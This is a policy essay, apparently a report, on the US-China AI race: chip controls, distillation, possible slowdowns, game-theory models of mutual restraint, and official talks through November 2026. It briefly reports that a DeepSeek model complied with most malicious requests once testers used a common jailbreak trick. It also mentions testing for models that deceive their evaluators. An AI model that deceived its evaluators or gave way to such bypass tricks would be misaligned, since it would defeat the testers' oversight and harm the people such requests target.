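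Much larger effects are possible. IFP thinks that tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise the American advantage to well over a hundred times, and that all its measures together might, in the best case, extend the lead to more than two years. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) aims for a lead of 12 to 24 months. These goals are ambitious but not absurd, since China still depends heavily on American hardware. American chips will supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027, according to 80,000 Hours, and the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China.

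Chip controls can also offset an American slowdown. If the United States halves its compute, the gap narrows by one doubling, and a control that halves Chinese compute restores the original gap. This calculation quantifies both Amodei's case for chip controls and Beijing's complaint about them.

The Chinese objection is therefore right about equal cuts in speed, partly right about pauses, and most clearly right about any slowdown that comes with tighter chip controls. It is wrong about a common ceiling and unilateral American cuts, because both would help the country that is behind. A Chinese negotiator who wants limits on AI but doesn't want China to stay permanently in second place should ask for a common ceiling.

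### Could the United States slow down alone and stay ahead?

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, argue that what matters is the size of the gap if American companies slowed down. To estimate it, they divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States. An American slowdown would leave the first part alone and shrink at least some of the second.

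ChinaTalk uses this kind of reasoning to conclude that the United States could slow down alone and keep its lead. That conclusion conflicts with Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. David Sacks takes a stricter view than either, saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead", so "every month counts".

These views differ partly because they concern different slowdowns. A company that gives up half its chips but keeps adding new ones at the old rate loses ground once, then advances as fast as before. A company that limits itself to half speed loses more ground every month. ChinaTalk's compute arithmetic describes the first company, while Amodei's proposal to limit the rate of progress sounds more like the second.

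If only American companies slowed to half speed and stayed there, Chinese developers would catch up in 14 months at their present pace. If Chinese developers also lost everything they gain from fast following, they would effectively start 13 months behind and need 26 months. The longer estimate is probably more accurate at first, because they would have fewer new American models to learn from. Either way, they would still catch up. If American companies stopped completely, it would take Chinese developers between seven and 13 months.

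Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety research, but by the same numbers, the US lead may be too short for that. A 12-month American delay would just fit within the 13-month lead that IFP attributes to compute, provided China gains nothing by copying. A two-year delay would exceed that lead, so a slowdown that long without China would require something close to IFP's best case of more than two years.

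### What the new defences change

American companies are already trying to stop distillation, and early results look strong. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for signs that a customer is harvesting answers. Anthropic says this has cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. In OpenAI's tests, attackers recovered hidden reasoning 54% of the time before the changes and less than 1% afterwards, according to ChinaTalk. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has also begun charging for requests its model refuses, which makes failed attempts expensive, and that the measures might cost it 5–7% of its revenue. Anthropic's willingness to accept that loss suggests it thinks the measures help.

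A 90% cut in data could still leave a determined distiller with enough, while a 99% cut might not. Ho writes that about 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process, are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. A 90% cut would reduce that to 10 billion, still more than twice what is needed for R1, but a 99% cut would reduce it to 1 billion, which is too little. R1 is an old model, and copying a modern agent surely takes more data.

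Hidden reasoning is also less of an obstacle in programming, where Chinese developers have probably copied the most. A customer who uses Claude to write software can see each action it takes, such as editing a file or running a test. A Chinese company can train its own model on those actions, check the resulting code automatically and let the model practise further. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and some sell their users' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the new safeguards.

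Some signs suggest that Chinese developers are already struggling. Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases because it lost access to rented chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly having trouble with hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that the gap of three to six months might widen to nine. But reports about two companies over a few weeks are weak evidence, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind on Raschka's measure when Moonshot published its weights, also in November.

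If the defences hold, the American lead would grow towards the 13 months that the difference in compute implies. That would make an American slowdown safer, because American companies would have more of a lead to give up. But it would also become riskier, because Chinese progress would no longer depend on American releases. An American slowdown would no longer slow China too, so each month of delay would shorten the lead by a full month, much as Amodei assumes. Release delays would lose most of their special advantage, because Chinese developers would already have little to learn from a released model.

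Losing access to American models could also make Chinese companies better able to overtake American ones in the long run. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has forbidden its AI division to distil other companies' models. One report attributed the ban to fear of the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost, translated in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, attributed it to Zhang's view that copying Claude can at best keep closing the gap and will hardly ever let ByteDance surpass it. If ByteDance learned to do without Claude, it would follow more slowly in 2027 but might become a more dangerous competitor later.

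Recursive self-improvement could make these calculations wrong. They assume that a month brings the same amount of progress in any year, but Mowshowitz already describes the months as "denser" than they used to be. Ho expects that frontier companies will increasingly use their best models to speed up their own research, which would widen the gap even if the ratio of compute stayed the same. A slowdown that kept American companies from using AI for research would then give up an advantage that the calculations leave out, and the lead could disappear in less than 14 months. If Chinese companies reached that stage while American ones held back, seven months might matter much more than they do today.

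ChinaTalk's conclusion is convincing for release delays and moderate cuts in compute, and plausible for a slowdown to half speed that lasts about a year. For anything longer or stricter, Amodei's rule is the safer guide, and the United States would need either tighter controls or Chinese agreement. American officials would still have to decide how much of the lead they should be willing to give up. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that she asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and that none of them had a clear answer.

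## Why neither government wants to slow first

The US government won't slow down for fear of falling behind China, which won't slow down while it is behind. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei published his essay, reporters in Ireland asked Donald Trump whether the AI industry should slow down. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He also suggested that winning would help to deal with the risks (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

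### The American refusal

Trump refuses to slow down because he thinks that the race with China decides everything and that the danger from AI is imaginary. On 14 September, in a phone call that a Los Angeles conference heard live, he told Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, that robots would not take over the world and that "it's a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Someone concerned only with the race might still accept a slowdown that bound China equally, but someone who thinks the danger is imaginary would expect any slowdown to hold back progress without preventing any harm.

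Trump has since softened a little. On 29 September he announced that he and the heads of several AI companies had signed an accord for the industry to police itself through internal and external reviews, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In a CBS interview in November, after the Democrats had won the midterm elections, he said he didn't "mind guardrails" and would work with Democrats on them. But he rejected any rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* also quotes his claim that China has none, though China has binding rules for public AI services.

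Later in November, at the Shenzhen summit, Trump followed his call for care with a warning that the United States would not allow any "globalist" regulation, or anything else that might control or restrain the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine, citing Fox News. The two November statements are compatible if he would accept American rules that he controls but not rules that other governments help to write, which a joint slowdown would need.

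Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, told the Economic Club of New York in June that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us", ranking it above safety and job losses (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September he said there was "no day after tomorrow" if China won, and that the large American defence budget would not help, as Bloomberg reported in *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. At another event that day, he said that Chinese companies distil American models and "can never get ahead of us". On that view, China could win only if its companies stopped copying and made advances of their own.

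Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, makes the same argument about Congress. He told CNN on 13 September that an emergency moratorium was out of the question "because China will overlap us", according to TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. Two days later he also rejected a transnational AI regulator, although he expected Trump and Xi to "make commitments to one another". But he said of companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should," according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told worried companies that he would support their decision to slow down and that they didn't need anyone's permission.

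These two positions are hard to reconcile. If every leading American company slowed down voluntarily, the United States would lose as much ground to China as it would if Congress ordered them to. Johnson and Sacks may expect that few companies would do so. But their willingness to allow a voluntary slowdown suggests that they object to government control at least as much as to a smaller lead, and a Chinese promise to slow down would not address the first objection.

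Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, was milder than Trump. He called Amodei's safeguards "actually pretty sensible moves" on the same Sunday that Trump blamed "negative forces" for the warnings, according to The Business Times' *'Whoever wins AI wins'*. But he also called AI safety a "solvable problem", and he was praising steps such as outside evaluators, which an official can support without accepting a limit on how fast AI is developed.

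### The untested claim about China

All these refusals assume that China would carry on while the United States held back, which some critics in the United States doubt. Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023) that competition with China was a poor reason to avoid regulating AI, because Chinese models trailed well behind and Chinese developers already worked under heavy restrictions. The first reason has since lost much of its force. The physicist Max Tegmark's argument in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) depends less on the size of the gap. He thinks each government has a selfish reason to stop its own companies from building AI that nobody can control, because the government itself would lose power to it.

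No American administration is known to have offered Beijing a joint slowdown and been refused, so the claim that China will never slow down is untested. The chatbot delays of 2023 show that Beijing can hold its own companies back, but not that it would limit training. The Chinese refusals since September were responses to a proposal that came with tighter chip controls, so they don't show how Beijing would respond to an offer without those controls. Washington would lose little by making such an offer, as long as it did not have to slow down before getting an answer.

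### Acts that each side reads as hostile

On 8 September, sixteen days before Xi was due at the White House, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, using many cloud platforms and resellers to avoid detection. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about this. CyberScoop quotes the agencies describing distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

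The last of these claims is the most contestable, because estimates of distillation's value vary widely. The agencies also advised American companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, so that the stolen data is less useful. This is a reasonable defence against copying, but Chinese customers who aren't distilling may still wonder whether the answers they pay for have been altered.

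China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis. It called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said that American developers had themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models. It also complained that security agencies were intervening in ordinary commerce for private companies, according to National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry is right that distillation is normal, but the two cases are less alike than it suggested, because Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to use, while the American companies forbid distillation in their terms and try to block it.

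The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. In the same statement, it said China was willing to hold constructive talks on AI, Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning also told the United States to stop making unfounded accusations and called for more cooperation, according to Associated Press' *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

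The second American measure came in November, when Washington tightened its rules on advanced chips in third-country data centres, where Chinese companies rent compute. American officials see the rule as closing a loophole, since a rented chip trains a model as well as an owned one, while Chinese companies see the United States now restricting their business outside both countries.

The rule appeared in the week of the Shenzhen summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes "fresh friction" over chips behind the hugs and compliments. In his opening remarks to Trump, Xi spoke of managing differences and building on recent progress. Both men had reason to keep the dispute quiet, because their countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 and they expected to meet again in December.

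This pattern can continue even if neither government intends harm. Robert Jervis's 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* describes how many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make its rivals less safe, and the rivals respond in kind. American officials see chip controls as protection against a dangerous competitor. Chinese officials see them as a reason to build their own chips and to take whatever they can learn from American models. American officials then treat that response as proof that the controls were necessary.

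### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Game theorists have two standard ways to describe such a standoff, which lead to very different advice. One is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Albert Tucker later added the story of two suspects whom the police question separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if both had kept quiet.

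Suppose that each government most wants to race while the other slows down, followed by both slowing down, then both racing, and least wants to slow down alone. Racing then gets the United States its preferred outcome if China slows down and avoids its worst outcome if China races. The same is true for China, so both race, although both would prefer a joint slowdown. Confidence in the other side doesn't help, because even a government that is certain its rival will slow down does better by racing. Only a change in the payoffs can help, such as a penalty for breaking an agreement.

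When a game is repeated, players can punish each other for defecting. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) describes Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The winning strategy cooperated first and then copied its opponent's last move. This works only if the players expect to meet often enough for retaliation to matter. Someone who thinks that "whoever wins AI wins" expects a last round, after which the loser can't retaliate. The prospect of recursive self-improvement makes that expectation easier to believe.

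In the assurance game, each side likes joint restraint best. The usual example is the stag hunt from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays in position, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay. Joint restraint therefore depends on each side's confidence that the other will hold back, and a credible promise can be enough.

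### A worked example

The following payoffs are an illustration, and nobody has measured them. Each cell gives the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States slows** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that one government assigns to the other slowing down. For that government, slowing down is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 0.5, so slowing down is the better choice if the government is more than 50% confident that the other will do the same. Below 50%, racing is the better choice even for a government that would much rather not race.

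If the slowdown freezes the gap, as Chinese engineers fear, the follower avoids some danger but stays in second place, so joint slowing is worth only 3.2 to it. Its average payoff from slowing becomes 1 + 2.2*p*, which reaches 2 + *p* only when *p* is about 0.83, so the follower now needs to be about 83% confident. If the frozen gap lowered the value of joint slowing below 3, no level of confidence would be enough, and the follower would be in a prisoner's dilemma. A common ceiling on capability could put the leader in the same position, because it would let the follower catch up.

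A government also needs less confidence that the other side will slow if it would lose less when the other side cheats. Suppose inspectors would notice cheating early enough to raise the payoff of slowing alone from 1 to 1.8. The follower with the frozen gap would then need only 50% confidence again. Jervis recommends this kind of change, as well as making joint restraint more valuable or exploitation less valuable. A short slowdown that either side can quickly reverse therefore requires much less trust than one that lasts for years.

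### When each side counts the other's gains

The example assumes each government cares only about its own payoff. Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that states also worry about relative gains, meaning how much better or worse they do than a rival. A state may refuse a deal that makes it better off if the deal helps its rival more, since the rival could later use the advantage against it. Grieco wrote a state's utility as *U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is the state's own payoff, *W* is its partner's, and *k* is how much the state cares about the difference.

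The formula leaves joint slowing at 4 in the table because the two countries' payoffs are equal. Racing alone rises from 3 to 3 + 2*k*, since the racer also values its two-point lead. Once *k* is greater than 0.5, racing alone is worth more than joint slowing, and the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. This can happen just because each country cares more about its position relative to the other, even if neither has become greedier or less afraid of AI.

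Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead implies a very high *k*. Many Chinese complaints are also about position. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told The Straits Times that China sees the American "zero sum" mindset as the main problem, because Washington hopes to widen the gap. In a purely zero-sum contest, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the two sides would have nothing to negotiate. But the governments have agreed to an alert channel, so they evidently think they share some interests.

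### Which game the evidence fits

Trump's statements fit neither game especially well. If the dangers are a hoax, the United States is better off if both countries race than if both slow down. Game theorists call this "deadlock", and no promise or inspection can resolve it. His November remark about guardrails suggests that he may take some risks more seriously than he did in September, but he still opposed shared rules. Chinese leaders do say publicly that losing control of AI is a real danger, and an assurance game requires them to believe this. But they have not said they would prefer a joint slowdown to catching up.

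Hostility between competitors can make an AI race more dangerous, according to a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, several teams each choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed. The first to finish wins, and the more safety the winner gave up, the more likely a disaster. "Enmity" ranges from zero, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to one, when it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. With no enmity, every team takes full precautions. Adding more teams can also increase the danger.

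The model also had an unexpected result, which is that information can make things worse, because teams that know how close their rivals are have more reason to cut corners. This suggests that openness alone may not calm the race, although the model doesn't let teams sign an agreement and check that it is kept. The teams are also imaginary, so the model can't be used to measure how much enmity there is between Washington and Beijing.

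In the role-playing exercise Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies over several simulated years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 of these games. Races tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players did reach international agreements, but often struggled to make them hold. This looks more like an assurance game than a deadlock, because players in a deadlock would have no reason to reach agreements. But the lessons come from the facilitators' experience, without a controlled comparison, and the players did not face the pressures that real leaders do.

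The closest evidence on mutual perception comes from parallel survey experiments that Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran with members of the public in China and the United States, published in *World Politics* in 2024. The experiments were not about AI, but they found signs of security-dilemma thinking in both countries. Asking people to consider the other side's perspective, which many scholars recommend as a remedy, could backfire. Officials may think differently from the public, but they have to answer to it. Nobody appears to have published a survey of officials' estimates of the chance that the other country would keep to an AI slowdown, which is *p* in the example.

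Which game the governments are playing also depends on what they are negotiating. Amodei himself expects a strong temptation to cheat on any broad limit on the rate of progress, as Kumari notes, and thinks narrower agreements on dangerous uses or testing are easier. He seems right, because neither country would win the race by breaking a promise to report accidents, but one might by secretly training at full speed for a year. A broad slowdown probably resembles a prisoner's dilemma at present, while cooperation on accidents looks more like an assurance game.

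### Does safety need a lead, or does it need trust?

Many Americans who worry about AI still want a larger lead over China. Anthropic argues that in a close race, companies in both countries would feel more pressure to release models without proper precautions, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also says Chinese developers are less careful. In 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

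These figures are a reason to worry about a Chinese lead, but they are less useful for deciding how large an American lead should be. The leader would have time to be cautious, but could use the extra months to build stronger models instead.

The claim that a US lead also makes China willing to negotiate is weaker. Bessent says the Chinese are willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead", and Anthropic similarly thinks engagement works best when the United States has a large advantage. But Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group and Xu Zhijun of Huawei both link Chinese concern about frontier risks to China catching up. If they are right, a much wider gap might keep China talking about chips but lead it to see the dangers of frontier AI as a problem for other countries.

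The race model can be used to weigh the two cases. When there are two teams and both know their relative positions, the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between them, up to a maximum of one. If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.6, again as an illustration, the leader keeps half of the possible precautions. If chip controls raise the lead to 0.4 without changing enmity, that share rises to about 67%. But if they also raise enmity to 0.9, it falls to about 44%, so the leader is less careful than before despite being further ahead.

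So far the distillation accusation and the chip rule haven't visibly stopped the two governments from working together. Bessent met his Chinese counterpart twelve days after the accusation, and the two presidents still agreed to set up the alert channel. In November Bessent said the countries should have "no illusions" about their differences while they worked on shared risks, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks an alert channel doesn't require strategic trust, only an acknowledgement that both sides are vulnerable. A long joint slowdown would require far more trust, and new restrictions reduce it.

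## Official talks from Geneva in 2024 to Shenzhen in 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in 2024, and Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. No known official text from any of these meetings commits either government to slow AI development. The two governments agreed in 2024 to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and they have also agreed to hold a dialogue and set up an alert channel. American officials have since announced further agreements that Beijing has not confirmed.

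### Geneva, May 2024

Joe Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023 and agreed to hold government talks on AI. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese side.

The Americans wanted to explain which risks worried them and to hear how Beijing saw them. They told reporters beforehand that they expected no agreement and would not negotiate over their technology restrictions. Afterwards the White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side said it had objected to the American restrictions, and it repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

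The Geneva talks produced no joint statement and set no date for a second round, and no second round is known to have taken place. The talks depended on a decision the two presidents had made six months earlier, and there was no regular meeting to keep them going. The delegates also had little to offer each other, because the Americans could not discuss chips and the Chinese foreign ministry does not regulate AI companies.

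### The nuclear statement of November 2024 and the lull

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, their last meeting during Biden's presidency. They agreed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and said that both countries should develop military AI prudently. Unofficial meetings had helped prepare the nuclear statement. The United States had already made a similar promise on its own in 2022, so the new part was China's agreement.

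The statement is narrow. It covers only the decision to launch, so either country could still use AI to detect incoming missiles or to advise a president who has ten minutes to respond. It also provides for no inspections, and it is hard to see how either government could check that the other was keeping its promise. But both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting, so each can cite the other's own words. It remains the most definite limit on AI that the two countries have jointly accepted.

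Trump returned to office two months later, and talks on AI risk stopped. He revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, and for most of 2025 the two governments argued about tariffs, chips and rare earths (metals used in many electronics and supplied mainly by China). When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China's official summary of the meeting listed AI as one of several possible areas of cooperation. No official action on AI safety is known to have resulted before spring 2026.

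### Beijing, May 2026

Trump paid a state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) presents the visit mainly as a success for American workers, farmers and industry. Xi wanted a new general description of relations between the two countries, and both governments now speak of a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability".

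The American and Chinese versions of that phrase have never matched for long. In May the White House based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". In September both governments wrote "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". By November Bessent was speaking of "balance and reciprocity", which again left out "respect". The two governments' AI announcements will probably differ in similar ways.

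The visit also brought AI back into official talks. Concordia AI's newsletter reported that the two countries were launching an AI dialogue, and Fudan University (2026) judged that the summit had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the governments. But the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described the promise of the new consultation channels as uncertain.

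Progress over the summer was slow. Bessent and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier in charge of economic policy, had met near Seoul just before the summit and did not meet again in person for about four months. In that time AI became a new source of conflict, mainly because of the American accusations about distillation.

### New York, 20 September 2026

Bessent and He met in New York on the Sunday before Xi's state visit to Washington. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, and Li Chenggang, China's top trade negotiator, also attended. They talked for hours about tariffs and investment as well as AI.

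Bessent told reporters that the two sides had agreed to set up a dialogue on AI to reach a common understanding of goals and threats, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*. He said the United States had also proposed a way for each country to notify the other of incidents that affect national security. He wanted "more transparency between the number one and the number two AI powers". Li said the atmosphere had been good and that a working group would continue the next day.

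The official Chinese account was much shorter. Xinhua's report, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), called the economic and trade consultations "candid, in-depth and constructive" but had only one sentence on AI, which said the teams had also discussed it. The report mentioned neither a new dialogue nor the American proposal. Chinese officials were probably being cautious about timing, since Xi would be in Washington three days later and they had good reason to leave the announcement to him.

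### The Washington summit, 23–25 September 2026

Xi went to Washington with a message about keeping AI under human control. The Straits Times reported that Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The Business Times drew the same contrast in the headline of *'Under human control'* (2026). The two leaders still approved what Bessent and He had prepared, and the American proposal for incident notifications became an agreement within a week.

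After this meeting, the White House published a fact sheet late on 25 September, and China published a list of eight results the next day, with AI as the seventh. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American text, which says that the two countries "established" a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, that the next exchange "will occur by November 2026", and that they agreed to create a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) has the same three points in nearly the same words.

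The two accounts also differ slightly on timing. The White House wrote that the next exchange would happen *by* November, while Xinhua wrote *in* November. Only the American wording could mean a meeting in October. The Korea Times took the next exchange to be the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen, which would have made the deadline very easy to meet.

Both texts refer to the *next* exchange, so the governments evidently counted the New York talks as the first. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) also describes them as the countries' first AI dialogue. They were the first under the Trump administration, but US and Chinese officials had held AI talks in Geneva 28 months earlier.

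The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of AI. The Chinese list doesn't mention this and uses "AI" throughout. Five days earlier, Bessent had told reporters that the talks would be called the "US-China AI dialogue". In November, Trump said that Xi liked "super intelligence" too, but Chinese accounts of their meeting that week still used "AI". The name matters little, but the episode shows that the White House can describe something as agreed when Beijing neither confirms it nor acts on it.

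The two militaries agreed to finish a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum could help if an AI system caused a military scare, but it is a separate item from AI on the Chinese list, and nothing published about it refers to AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it set up because they could help stop disputes from escalating.

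### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent described the dialogue most fully in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, nine days before the presidents met again. He said the talks in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. According to The Straits Times, he also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology.

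Bessent expected the exchange on testing, but no Chinese text mentions it. If it happens, it would be the most substantial part of the dialogue so far, since in September the governments had agreed only to exchange views and report accidents. By comparing methods, American and Chinese testers could learn whether the other side was looking for the same dangers, such as models that deceive their evaluators. The exchange would also be a step towards limits that depend on test results.

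Xinhua covered the speech two days later in Shi and Liu's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (2026). The article reported Bessent's remark about shared risks and misunderstandings, but omitted the testing, the alert channel and his warning against illusions about the countries' differences. It also omitted his statement that the United States wanted to "de-risk, not to decouple", which was the headline of Newsroom America's report, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The Xinhua article was about goodwill at a gala dinner, so the omissions may mean little.

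Xinhua wrote that the two countries were "currently establishing" the dialogue, although the White House had described it as already established in September and Concordia AI had reported its launch in the spring. The governments have in effect announced the same dialogue several times, so anyone counting the announcements would greatly overestimate how much the two countries have talked.

### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

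Trump and Xi met for about an hour during the summit of Pacific Rim leaders. After his party's losses in the midterm elections, Trump wanted China to buy more American farm goods. Xi wanted a calm relationship and said the two sides should prevent disputes from escalating. Three days earlier, Washington had announced its new chip rule for overseas data centres.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports Xi as saying that the countries should strengthen "communication and coordination" against AI safety risks and make sure that AI always stays under human control. This was Xi's own appeal, and he had used almost the same words about human control in Shanghai in July. The only new agreement in the readout is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The readout does not mention the dialogue,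 the alert channel, guardrails or military AI.

The White House had still not published an account of the meeting when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* analysed it. The American version is known mainly from spoken remarks by Trump and Bessent over the next day or so, and they said much more than Xinhua did.

#### Humans in military decisions

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. His remarks, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), contain at least two different promises. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without human involvement.

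In a war, the broad promise would stop both countries from using drones that choose their own targets, while the narrow one would let a general order an attack and then leave thousands of such drones to carry it out. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. Neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

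No written statement released after the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, had no obvious reason to play down an American success. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to decide faster than their opponents. He thinks that without clear limits on which decisions are left to humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI's recommendations.

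Bessent probably did not invent the agreement. The presidents may well have said in conversation that people should stay in charge, which would fit Xi's public position, and no Chinese denial is known. But Bessent was listing the achievements of a trip that had produced few concrete results, so he had a reason to make a friendly exchange sound firmer than it was. Until Beijing confirms the agreement, the 2024 nuclear statement is much stronger evidence of what China has accepted.

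#### "Joint guardrails" and "minimum guardrails"

Trump said at the White House the same day that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that this was a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. Trump did not say what the guardrails would cover, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply.

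A similar phrase had appeared the day before in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The article attributes the agreement to both leaders but names no official who used the words and cites no document. The phrase may be a loose paraphrase of Trump, who told Fox News that week that he and Xi both wanted moderate AI regulation for safety, according to CNA. A short item on a finance website is too little evidence for something as important as a negotiated set of minimum rules.

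Trump could still accept such a deal despite his Shenzhen speech against "globalist" regulation, because he may see an agreement with Xi as different from rules written by an international body. China says it wants the United Nations to lead, but it has been willing to make AI agreements with Washington alone.

### What both governments confirm

The table covers the autumn meetings and includes only statements about AI.

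| Meeting | Both sides report | Only American officials report | Only Chinese officials report |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 20 September | They discussed AI | An agreement to set up a dialogue; an American proposal for incident notifications | Nothing more of substance |
| Washington, 23–25 September | A dialogue on risks and benefits; another exchange in or by November; a channel for AI incidents | An agreement to say "super intelligence" | Nothing more of substance |
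| Shenzhen, 19 November | AI safety came up | "Joint guardrails"; humans involved in major military decisions | Xi's appeal for closer coordination and human control |

The firmest results all come from the Washington talks, for which the governments had prepared parallel texts. After Shenzhen there was little shared text, and the Americans claimed more. It is therefore safer to treat the dialogue and the channel as agreed, and the guardrails and the military promise as American reports of a private conversation.

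None of the confirmed items would slow AI development in either country, because officials can exchange views and report accidents without limiting how fast companies train new models. The unconfirmed items might not slow it either. A promise to keep people involved in military operations limits how armed forces use AI, and "guardrails" is vague enough to include rules that don't affect the pace of development.

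### Did the November exchange take place?

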